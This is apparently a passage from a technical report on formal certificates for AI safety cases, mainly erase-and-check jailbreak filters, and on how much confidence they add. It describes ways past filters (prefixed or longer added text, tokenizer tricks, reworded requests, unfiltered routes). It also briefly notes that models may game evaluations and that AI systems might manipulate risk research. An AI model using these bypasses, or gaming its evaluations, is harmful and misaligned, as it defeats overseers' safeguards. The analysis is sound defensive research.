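Other developers' policies are similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds nine common elements. These include capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on deployment, but not formal verification.

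The legal provisions on thresholds also don't specify the type of evidence. Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they set thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. OpenAI's (2026) framework explains how its practices fit both sets of rules and keeps the company's earlier Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. Aviation is further along, since EASA's project with Collins Aerospace already treats formal methods as an anticipated way to meet certification objectives.

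### A filter argument in full

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can get a harmful request past a chatbot's safeguards by adding text to it. The evidence is an erase-and-check certificate, which proves that if the filter flags a request on its own, the wrapper also blocks that request followed by any 20 tokens or fewer. Five side-claims have to hold for this evidence to support the claim:

1. The text that attackers add falls inside the certified set.
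2. The filter flags the harmful request when it stands alone.
3. The certified filter is the one running in the product.
4. The proof is correct, and so is the program that applies it.
5. Every route to the model goes through the filter.

An attacker can get outside the certified set by putting text before the request or in the middle of it, or by adding more than 20 tokens. In a chat, all earlier messages count as text before the request unless the filter reads each message separately. To find out how much this matters, the developer can let red-teamers add text wherever they like and count how many of their attempts fall inside the certified set. If only a tenth do, the certificate is a minor part of the defence.

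Covering longer endings takes little extra computation if the filter reads from left to right and scores the text after every token, because by the end it has already scored every shorter version. If the system blocks at the first score above the threshold, nothing later in the text can undo that, so the certificate covers endings of any length. An October 2024 entry in the policy history published by Anthropic (2026) describes plans for a classifier that updates its score as the model writes. It would provide this guarantee for the model's answers if it stopped them at the first score above the threshold. The disadvantage is more false alarms. For example, a filter that correctly blocks "How do I build a bomb" would also block "How do I build a bomb shelter?"

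The certificate doesn't help with harmful requests that the filter misses even without added text. An attacker could, for example, present a request as a question about laboratory safety, and the blunt test requests that Kumar and colleagues used wouldn't reveal such a gap. Better evidence would come from testing the filter on requests written by chemists and biologists, past attempts at misuse, and rewordings that red-teamers find by trial and error. This is ordinary testing, so this part of the argument remains statistical.

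The deployed filter may differ from the one in the proof, because engineers may later change the threshold, the tokenizer or the number format. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes tying each safety result to a cryptographic hash of the component it describes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The release pipeline can then block a version that lacks the required evidence. Here the hash would have to cover the wrapper's settings as well as the filter's weights. Identical files can still give slightly different scores on different hardware, so the developer should count a request as caught only if its score clears the threshold by more than that difference.

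**The proof and the program.** Published theorems and certifiers have contained errors, including Cheng and colleagues' condition for masked prompts and the bugs found by Tobler and colleagues. The proof for erase-and-check is very short and easy to review, but more complicated certificates need a machine-checked proof or an independent checker. Red-teamers should also attack inside the certified set, because a single success there would show that something is wrong.

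Even a correct proof may cover slightly different inputs from the ones users send. For example, the erase-and-check theorem concerns tokens, but users type characters. If a request ends in "bomb" and the attacker adds "ard", the tokenizer may encode "bombard" as a single token. Erasing that token also removes "bomb", so none of the erased versions is the original request. The wrapper could erase one character at a time instead, but that would take more runs.

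**Other routes to the model.** This side-claim has already failed in practice. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months without the classifiers that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. The title of The Next Web's article, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, gives the scale of the gap. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and its disclosure raised the risk rating for known types of these weapons, though no higher than "low". A certificate for the classifiers would have remained true throughout without protecting any of those conversations.

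Anthropic deliberately gives certain users access to models whose output these classifiers don't restrict, so the safety case needs evidence about who those users are. It also needs a complete list of routes to the model, an automatic check that every logged response has a filter verdict, and regular tests of each route using requests the filter should block. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without these safeguards, so the argument also depends on the developer's security.

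A reviewer who accepts only the side-claims about the proof and the deployed version can still draw a narrower conclusion. On any route that uses the filter, it blocks every request it would flag without added text, even if someone appends up to 20 tokens. Red-teamers can therefore skip the search for short suffixes and spend their time on rewordings and unfiltered routes.

### Capabilities, safeguards and dispositions

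Certificates help most with arguments that safeguards hold. A filter or a permission check has a limited job, which its developer can often specify. The main concern is an attacker who searches for the worst input, and this is the case where a proof has the biggest advantage over random tests. Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between refusals by the model and refusals by a filter around it. A certificate for the filter supports a claim about control, but it is not evidence about the model's own behaviour.

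An argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability has to cover anything a determined user could get out of it. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original training compute. A robustness certificate covers only one set of weights and inputs close to particular examples. Suppose it proves that a model gives the wrong answer to a virology question and to every close variant of that question. The model might still answer correctly when prompted differently or after some fine-tuning. Capability tests in which experts try hard to draw out the model's abilities are much better evidence here.

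Current certificates probably also can't support an argument that the model's dispositions are trustworthy. "Would not deceive its developers" has no formal specification, and the claim has to hold in situations that nobody has listed. In principle, though, proofs would be especially valuable here. Buhl and colleagues point out that a model may change its behaviour to pass evaluations, which would make good test results misleading. A proof that covers all inputs in a set doesn't depend on whether the model can recognise a test.

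Anthropic warns in its policy that highly capable AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and manipulate it. With a proof checker, reviewers don't have to trust the reasoning in an AI-written proof, but an AI system could still mislead them by choosing a theorem that sounds stronger than it is.

### When the system changes

A certificate computed from a network's weights covers only those weights, so fine-tuning normally requires rerunning the verifier. Sometimes a simple bound is enough. Suppose a linear probe has a score of at least 0.4 throughout a certified region in which no activation vector is longer than 50. If retraining moves the probe's weight vector by a distance of 0.002, the score can change by at most 0.002 × 50 = 0.1. The score therefore stays at or above 0.3, and the certificate still holds.

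A certificate for an activation probe supports the safety argument only if the underlying model stays the same. Fine-tuning the model changes the activations that a given prompt produces, even if the probe is unchanged. The proof would still hold for the original region of activations, but harmful prompts might now produce activations outside it.

The theorem behind erase-and-check holds for any filter. After updating the filter, the developer has to repeat the tests on unmodified requests and check the new version's settings, but doesn't need a new proof. Since filters change often, this is a strong practical reason to prefer certificates that come from a wrapper around the filter.

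Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included regular classifier updates and rapid retraining after new jailbreaks. If certification takes a day, the developer has to choose between releasing an uncertified fix and leaving a known vulnerability unpatched for that day. Releasing the fix will usually be safer, but the safety case should then treat the certified claim as unresolved until the new proof is ready.

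Tools for smaller systems already track such open claims. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, built one for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. When the results of its probabilistic verification change, the tool regenerates the matching part of the GSN argument. Their wider design would also reopen a goal if monitoring showed that an assumption had failed, and would record how much work it takes to replace each piece of evidence. Yan and colleagues rerun formal checks on robot software and insert the results into the safety case, but a person still has to rewrite the requirements when they change.

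For frontier models, the harder problem is deciding which changes matter. Buhl and colleagues suggest updating a safety case at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak or a major enhancement. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier can update its model without notice, so a company that builds on that model may not learn of a change. The company could still rely on a certificate for a filter it runs itself, but not on one for claims about the supplier's model.

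### What a failed certificate is good for

A counterexample is often more useful to a developer than a proof. If it is text that someone could type, the developer can reproduce the failure, retrain the filter and add the text to the test set. A point in embedding space may not match any text, so the developer first has to find out whether an attacker could reach it. A counterexample can also show that the requirement was wrong, as most of the ACAS Xu violations did.

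A developer who can't fix the failure can still narrow the claim or add another safeguard. For instance, a filter that fails on long inputs could be limited to short ones, with a person reviewing the rest. An "unknown" verdict is weaker evidence, but it still belongs in the safety case. If a verifier proves 70% of the specifications, refutes 10% and leaves 20% open, a reader who sees only the 70% can't tell how many failures the developer already knows about.

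The effect of leaving out failures depends on the kind of evidence. A developer who runs 50 statistical tests and reports only the best one is probably reporting a lucky result. A deterministic proof stays true however many other proofs failed, so selective reporting misleads readers only about coverage. Probabilistic certificates are in between because each has a small chance of being false. If that chance is up to 0.1%, a collection of 1,000 could contain one false certificate on average.

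Developers may also overlook defeaters in their own arguments. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders join the search, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. They suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be correct, how much they would damage the argument and how much work they would take to resolve. In the filter example, unfiltered routes would probably rank first, since looking for them takes fairly little work and a single one can defeat the whole argument.

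### How a proof's authority spreads

The word "robust" makes it easy to claim too much. In a certificate, it might mean that the filter still blocks a flagged request after someone adds 20 tokens. In an executive summary, "the filter is certified robust" can become "the system is robust to jailbreaks". Barrett and colleagues list this kind of shift in meaning among the fallacies that can invalidate a safety case, and Lee and colleagues note that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's.

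Combining results can create the same problem. Zhao gives an example in which two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and suggests 0.6 as a conservative score for the pair. But if each score is the share of inputs on which a model is robust, one model could fail on 20% of inputs and the other on a different 40%, leaving only 40% on which both are certain to be right. If one wrong vote can decide the answer, the separate proofs guarantee a combined score of only 0.4.

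Barrett and colleagues recommend diagrams for decision-makers with little technical background. In such a diagram, a mathematical proof could easily look like the strongest part of the case while the side-claims next to it have almost no support. Marking unsupported side-claims as open would show readers where support is missing. The developer should also state the perturbation set, the proved property and the filter version wherever the certificate appears, including in the summary that executives read.

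## How much confidence a certificate adds

A rough estimate of how much safer a filter's certification makes the system requires three numbers: an upper bound $u$ on the failure rate without the certificate; the coverage $q$, which is the share of requests that fall inside the certified region; and the probability $d$ that at least one side-claim is false.

Outside the region, requests still fail at a rate of up to $u$. Inside it, the failure rate is zero if the side-claims hold, and goes back to at most $u$ if one of them is false. Averaged over all requests and both possibilities, the failure rate is at most

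$$u\,(qd + 1 - q)$$

The table shows this bound for $u = 1\%$.

| Coverage $q$ | $d = 0$ | $d = 2\%$ | $d = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.950% | 0.951% | 0.955% |
| 50% | 0.500% | 0.510% | 0.550% |
| 95% | 0.050% | 0.069% | 0.145% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.020% | 0.100% |

A certificate with 5% coverage barely lowers the bound, however good the proof is, while one with 95% coverage and $d = 2\%$ lowers it by a factor of about 14. With full coverage the bound is $ud$, so only doubt about the side-claims keeps it above zero.

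The part of the formula for the certified region is an example of what Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call "chain of confidence" reasoning in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They multiply the risk if the argument is right by the probability that it is right, do the same for the case where it is wrong, and add the two. The second term usually dominates when the target is very small. For a target of $10^{-16}$ failures per request, as in the earlier example of a billion requests a year, even full coverage would require $d$ to be below $10^{-14}$ if $u$ is 1%, which is more confidence than anyone could justify in a set of side-claims.

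### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 0.069% is an average of two cases. There is a 98% chance that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, and a 2% chance that it could be as high as 1%.

The calculation also needs $u$ to hold separately inside and outside the certified region, which an ordinary test record doesn't show. Suppose 300 random tests produce no failures, giving the usual 95% bound of about 1%, and a certificate then covers 95% of requests. The overall failure rate could still be 1%, because the other 5% of requests could fail 20% of the time, and only about 15 of the 300 tests covered them. The certificate alone therefore doesn't improve the bound. To show that $u$ holds in both regions, the developer has to run about 300 tests outside the certified region, and another 300 inside it in case a side-claim is false.

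Coverage also depends on who sends the requests. If an attacker sends only requests from outside the region, $q$ is zero and the bound returns to $u$, or 1%. Even 1% is optimistic if $u$ was estimated from ordinary traffic, since attackers look for requests that make the model fail.

### Weighing small regions by how often they occur

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use many small regions instead of one. They divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that all its inputs should have the same label. The overall failure rate is then

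$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate in cell $i$ and $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls there. These probabilities make up the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system.

The method estimates $\lambda_i$ by sampling, but a formal proof could replace the samples. If a proof covers only part of a cell, the assessor can count the rest as failing. (The paper sets the failure rate to the covered share, but it should be the uncovered share.) A proof that falls slightly short of the cell's edges then adds very little. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values, so a certified box 90% as wide as its cell fills only $0.9^{784}$, or about $10^{-36}$, of the cell's volume. If inputs are spread evenly over the cell, as the method assumes, the assessor would still set the cell's failure rate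 to almost 1.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average failure rate of cells | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the square, the weighted rate is higher than the plain average because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its errors. For digits, it is only about a third of the average. A count of certified inputs that ignores how often they occur could therefore be wrong in either direction.

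The published 97.5% upper bound for the square, 0.4899%, is also doubtful. It is right only if the column labelled as variances actually contains standard deviations. If the label is correct, the paper's formula gives about 0.88%.

The image results have no upper bounds. Zhao and colleagues compressed the images to 8 or 16 numbers, divided this smaller space into cells and checked only the most frequent ones. For digits, this still meant checking 170,000 cells. They suggest an assessor could count all unchecked cells as failing. If those cells receive 1% of inputs, this adds a percentage point to the estimate, which is far too much for a safety-critical claim.

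In a cell without labelled data, the method takes the network's most common answer as the correct one, so a region where the network is consistently wrong counts as reliable. For a language model, nearly every new prompt would fall in an unlabelled cell. A cell of similar prompts may also have no single right answer, as with the pipe bomb and bath bomb questions.

### Starting from partial beliefs

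Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution assigned before testing to the possible failure rates. Assessors rarely have good grounds for a complete prior, so Bishop, Strigini and co-authors developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method gives the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

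Suppose an assessor is 98% sure that a component never fails, and is unwilling to say anything else about its failure rate. The worst prior puts the other 2% on a single failure rate $p$. After $n$ tests without a failure, the probability that the next request fails is

$$\frac{0.02\,p\,(1-p)^n}{0.98 + 0.02\,(1-p)^n}$$

For 300 tests, this is largest when $p$ is about 1/300, where it equals 0.0025%. A component with a much higher failure rate would probably have failed a test, and one with a much lower rate is unlikely to fail on the next request. Without the initial 98% belief, the method would give no useful bound, because testing cannot change a prior that puts all its probability on a single high failure rate. A proof can help justify that initial belief.

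The result is much less reassuring over a long deployment. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software keeps running without failure. In the example, the 2% probability could all belong to a failure rate of one in ten million. A component with that failure rate would almost certainly pass 300 tests and almost certainly fail at some point in a billion requests. Passing the tests therefore leaves the guaranteed probability of a billion requests without failure at about 98%. A proof can raise that probability, whereas a few hundred more tests would leave it almost unchanged.

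These examples treat tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. For example, 300 prompts might consist of 30 versions of each of ten templates. If all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run ten tests, and the 95% bound is 26% instead of 1%.

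### Components that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses systems in which either of two channels can prevent an accident. The work grew out of the assessment of the UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where a much simpler hard-wired system backs up a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code.

The complex channel, A, fails on a random request with probability $p_A$. The simple channel, B, may be perfect, meaning that it never has a critical failure, and $p_B$ is the probability that it isn't perfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that the whole system fails on a random request is then at most

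$$p_A \times p_B$$

The probabilities multiply because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the request, so learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on a given request. The failure rates of two ordinary channels don't multiply this way, because a request that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

Assessors can still be wrong about both channels for the same reason, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability $C$ for such common causes and suggest $10^{-5}$ as a plausible, conservative value. If $p_A$ is $10^{-4}$ and $p_B$ is 1%, the total is $10^{-5} + 10^{-6}$, so common causes account for over 90% of it, and a better proof about B could reduce it by less than 10%.

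In an AI agent that makes payments, A could be the model's own judgement and B a short program that enforces a spending limit. An attacker who can always fool the model raises $p_A$ to one but does not change $p_B$. The bound is then a 1% chance that the spending limit has any exploitable flaw, which is much better than a 1% success rate for each attempt.

The same argument is hard to make for a filter that reads free text. A certificate for small edits doesn't cover most texts, so it gives little reason to think the filter never fails. Littlewood and Rushby also distinguish a perfect system from one with a valid proof, because the specification behind the proof may be wrong.

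### Adding and multiplying doubts

In the earlier filter example, $q$ accounts for attackers who add text outside the certified set. The other four side-claims go into $d$. Suppose a reviewer gives each of these four a 0.5% chance of being false. If at most one can be false, $d$ is the sum, 2%. If they are independent, $d$ is 1.985%, and if they are either all true or all false, it is 0.5%. At 95% coverage, the overall bound is therefore between 0.055% and 0.069%.

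The sum of the doubts is thus an upper limit on doubt about the whole argument, even if the individual doubts are dependent. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this method assumes independence, but the method is demanding. In their calculation for a small part of a cyber safety case, each of seven components needs a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method that Barrett and colleagues applied, no longer recommend summing doubts or multiplying confidences for general use. Both calculations give very low confidence in large arguments and mostly ignore how the claims relate. Multiplying is right when each claim is conditional on the ones before it. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average for claims that cover separate hazards.

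Two kinds of evidence for the same claim can also strengthen each other. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and code analysis gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, both methods are wrong with probability 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the doubts overlap completely, it stays at 95%. Red teaming and a certificate for the same filter share at least one doubt, since neither covers a route that bypasses the filter.

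Splitting a claim into parts can inflate the average confidence. Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed twelve methods of this kind, pointed out that confidences of 95% and 50% in two claims average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally into parts. The risk seems real for certificates, because a verifier can produce thousands of nearly identical proofs.

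They guard against such results by checking the logic and resolving defeaters before calculating anything. If a reviewer thinks a side-claim is probably false, the assessment stops there, so the doubt isn't hidden in an average.

### Certificates, tests and red teaming

For random faults, one can compare a certificate directly with more testing. Suppose a developer can run only 600 tests, none fails, and $d$ is 2%.

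| Evidence | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 600 tests across all requests, no certificate | 0.50% |
| Certificate with 5% coverage, 300 tests inside and 300 outside | 0.95% |
| Certificate with 95% coverage, 300 tests inside and 300 outside | 0.069% |

Splitting the tests in this way beats spreading them over all requests only if the certificate covers more than about 51% of requests. At 95% coverage, the certificate is worth about 3,700 extra tests. The comparison slightly favours the certificate, because the two 95% bounds are only guaranteed to hold jointly with 90% confidence. Running 3,700 tests is probably less work than a difficult proof if a program can grade the results, but a specialist who needs five minutes for each would take over 300 hours.

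More random tests are of little use against a deliberate attack, so the choice there is mainly between a certificate and red teaming. Which is better depends on what else the attacker can do. Suppose an attacker has ten independent methods, each with a 20% chance of defeating the system. The chance that at least one works is 89%. A certificate that completely rules out one method lowers this to 87%. Red teaming that leads to fixes and reduces each method's chance to 15% lowers the overall chance to 80%. Certificates would have to rule out three of the ten methods to do better.

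These numbers are invented, but they are a reason to put most of the effort for a general chatbot into red teaming, because attackers have many methods and current certificates cover few of them. Certificates are more useful for a component with a small, fixed set of inputs. If a proof covers every input the component accepts, an attacker cannot find one that violates the proven property, and no number of failed red-team attempts gives the same assurance.

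### What developers can measure now

| Quantity | Measurable for a frontier model | Mostly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate $u$ | Failures in a random sample of logged requests | Very rare failures and new attacks |
| Coverage $q$ | Share of logged requests and red-team attempts inside the certified set | Share of future attacks |
| Doubt $d$ | Whether the deployed files match, and whether each logged response has a filter verdict | Unknown routes and undiscovered errors in the proof |
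| Imperfection $p_B$ and common causes $C$ | Little, apart from failures that disprove perfection | Almost everything |

Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Such testing requires inputs that match real use and a reliable way to tell whether each output is correct. Correctness is harder to judge reliably for a chatbot than for a reactor protection system.

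Coverage is easier to measure. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen red-team attempts fall inside the certified set, the 95% interval for the share of that team's attempts inside the set is roughly 4% to 6.5%. Applying this estimate to other attackers requires judgement.

To make such judgements more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method in which language models, rather than experts, give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise their answers. This could make the process easier to inspect, but models with similar training may produce the same wrong estimate.

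A reviewer can at least check how much a judgement affects the bound. Raising $d$ from 1% to 20% moves the bound only from 0.951% to 0.960% at 5% coverage, but from 0.06% to 0.24% at 95% coverage. It therefore makes sense to measure coverage first and work on estimating $d$ only if coverage is high.
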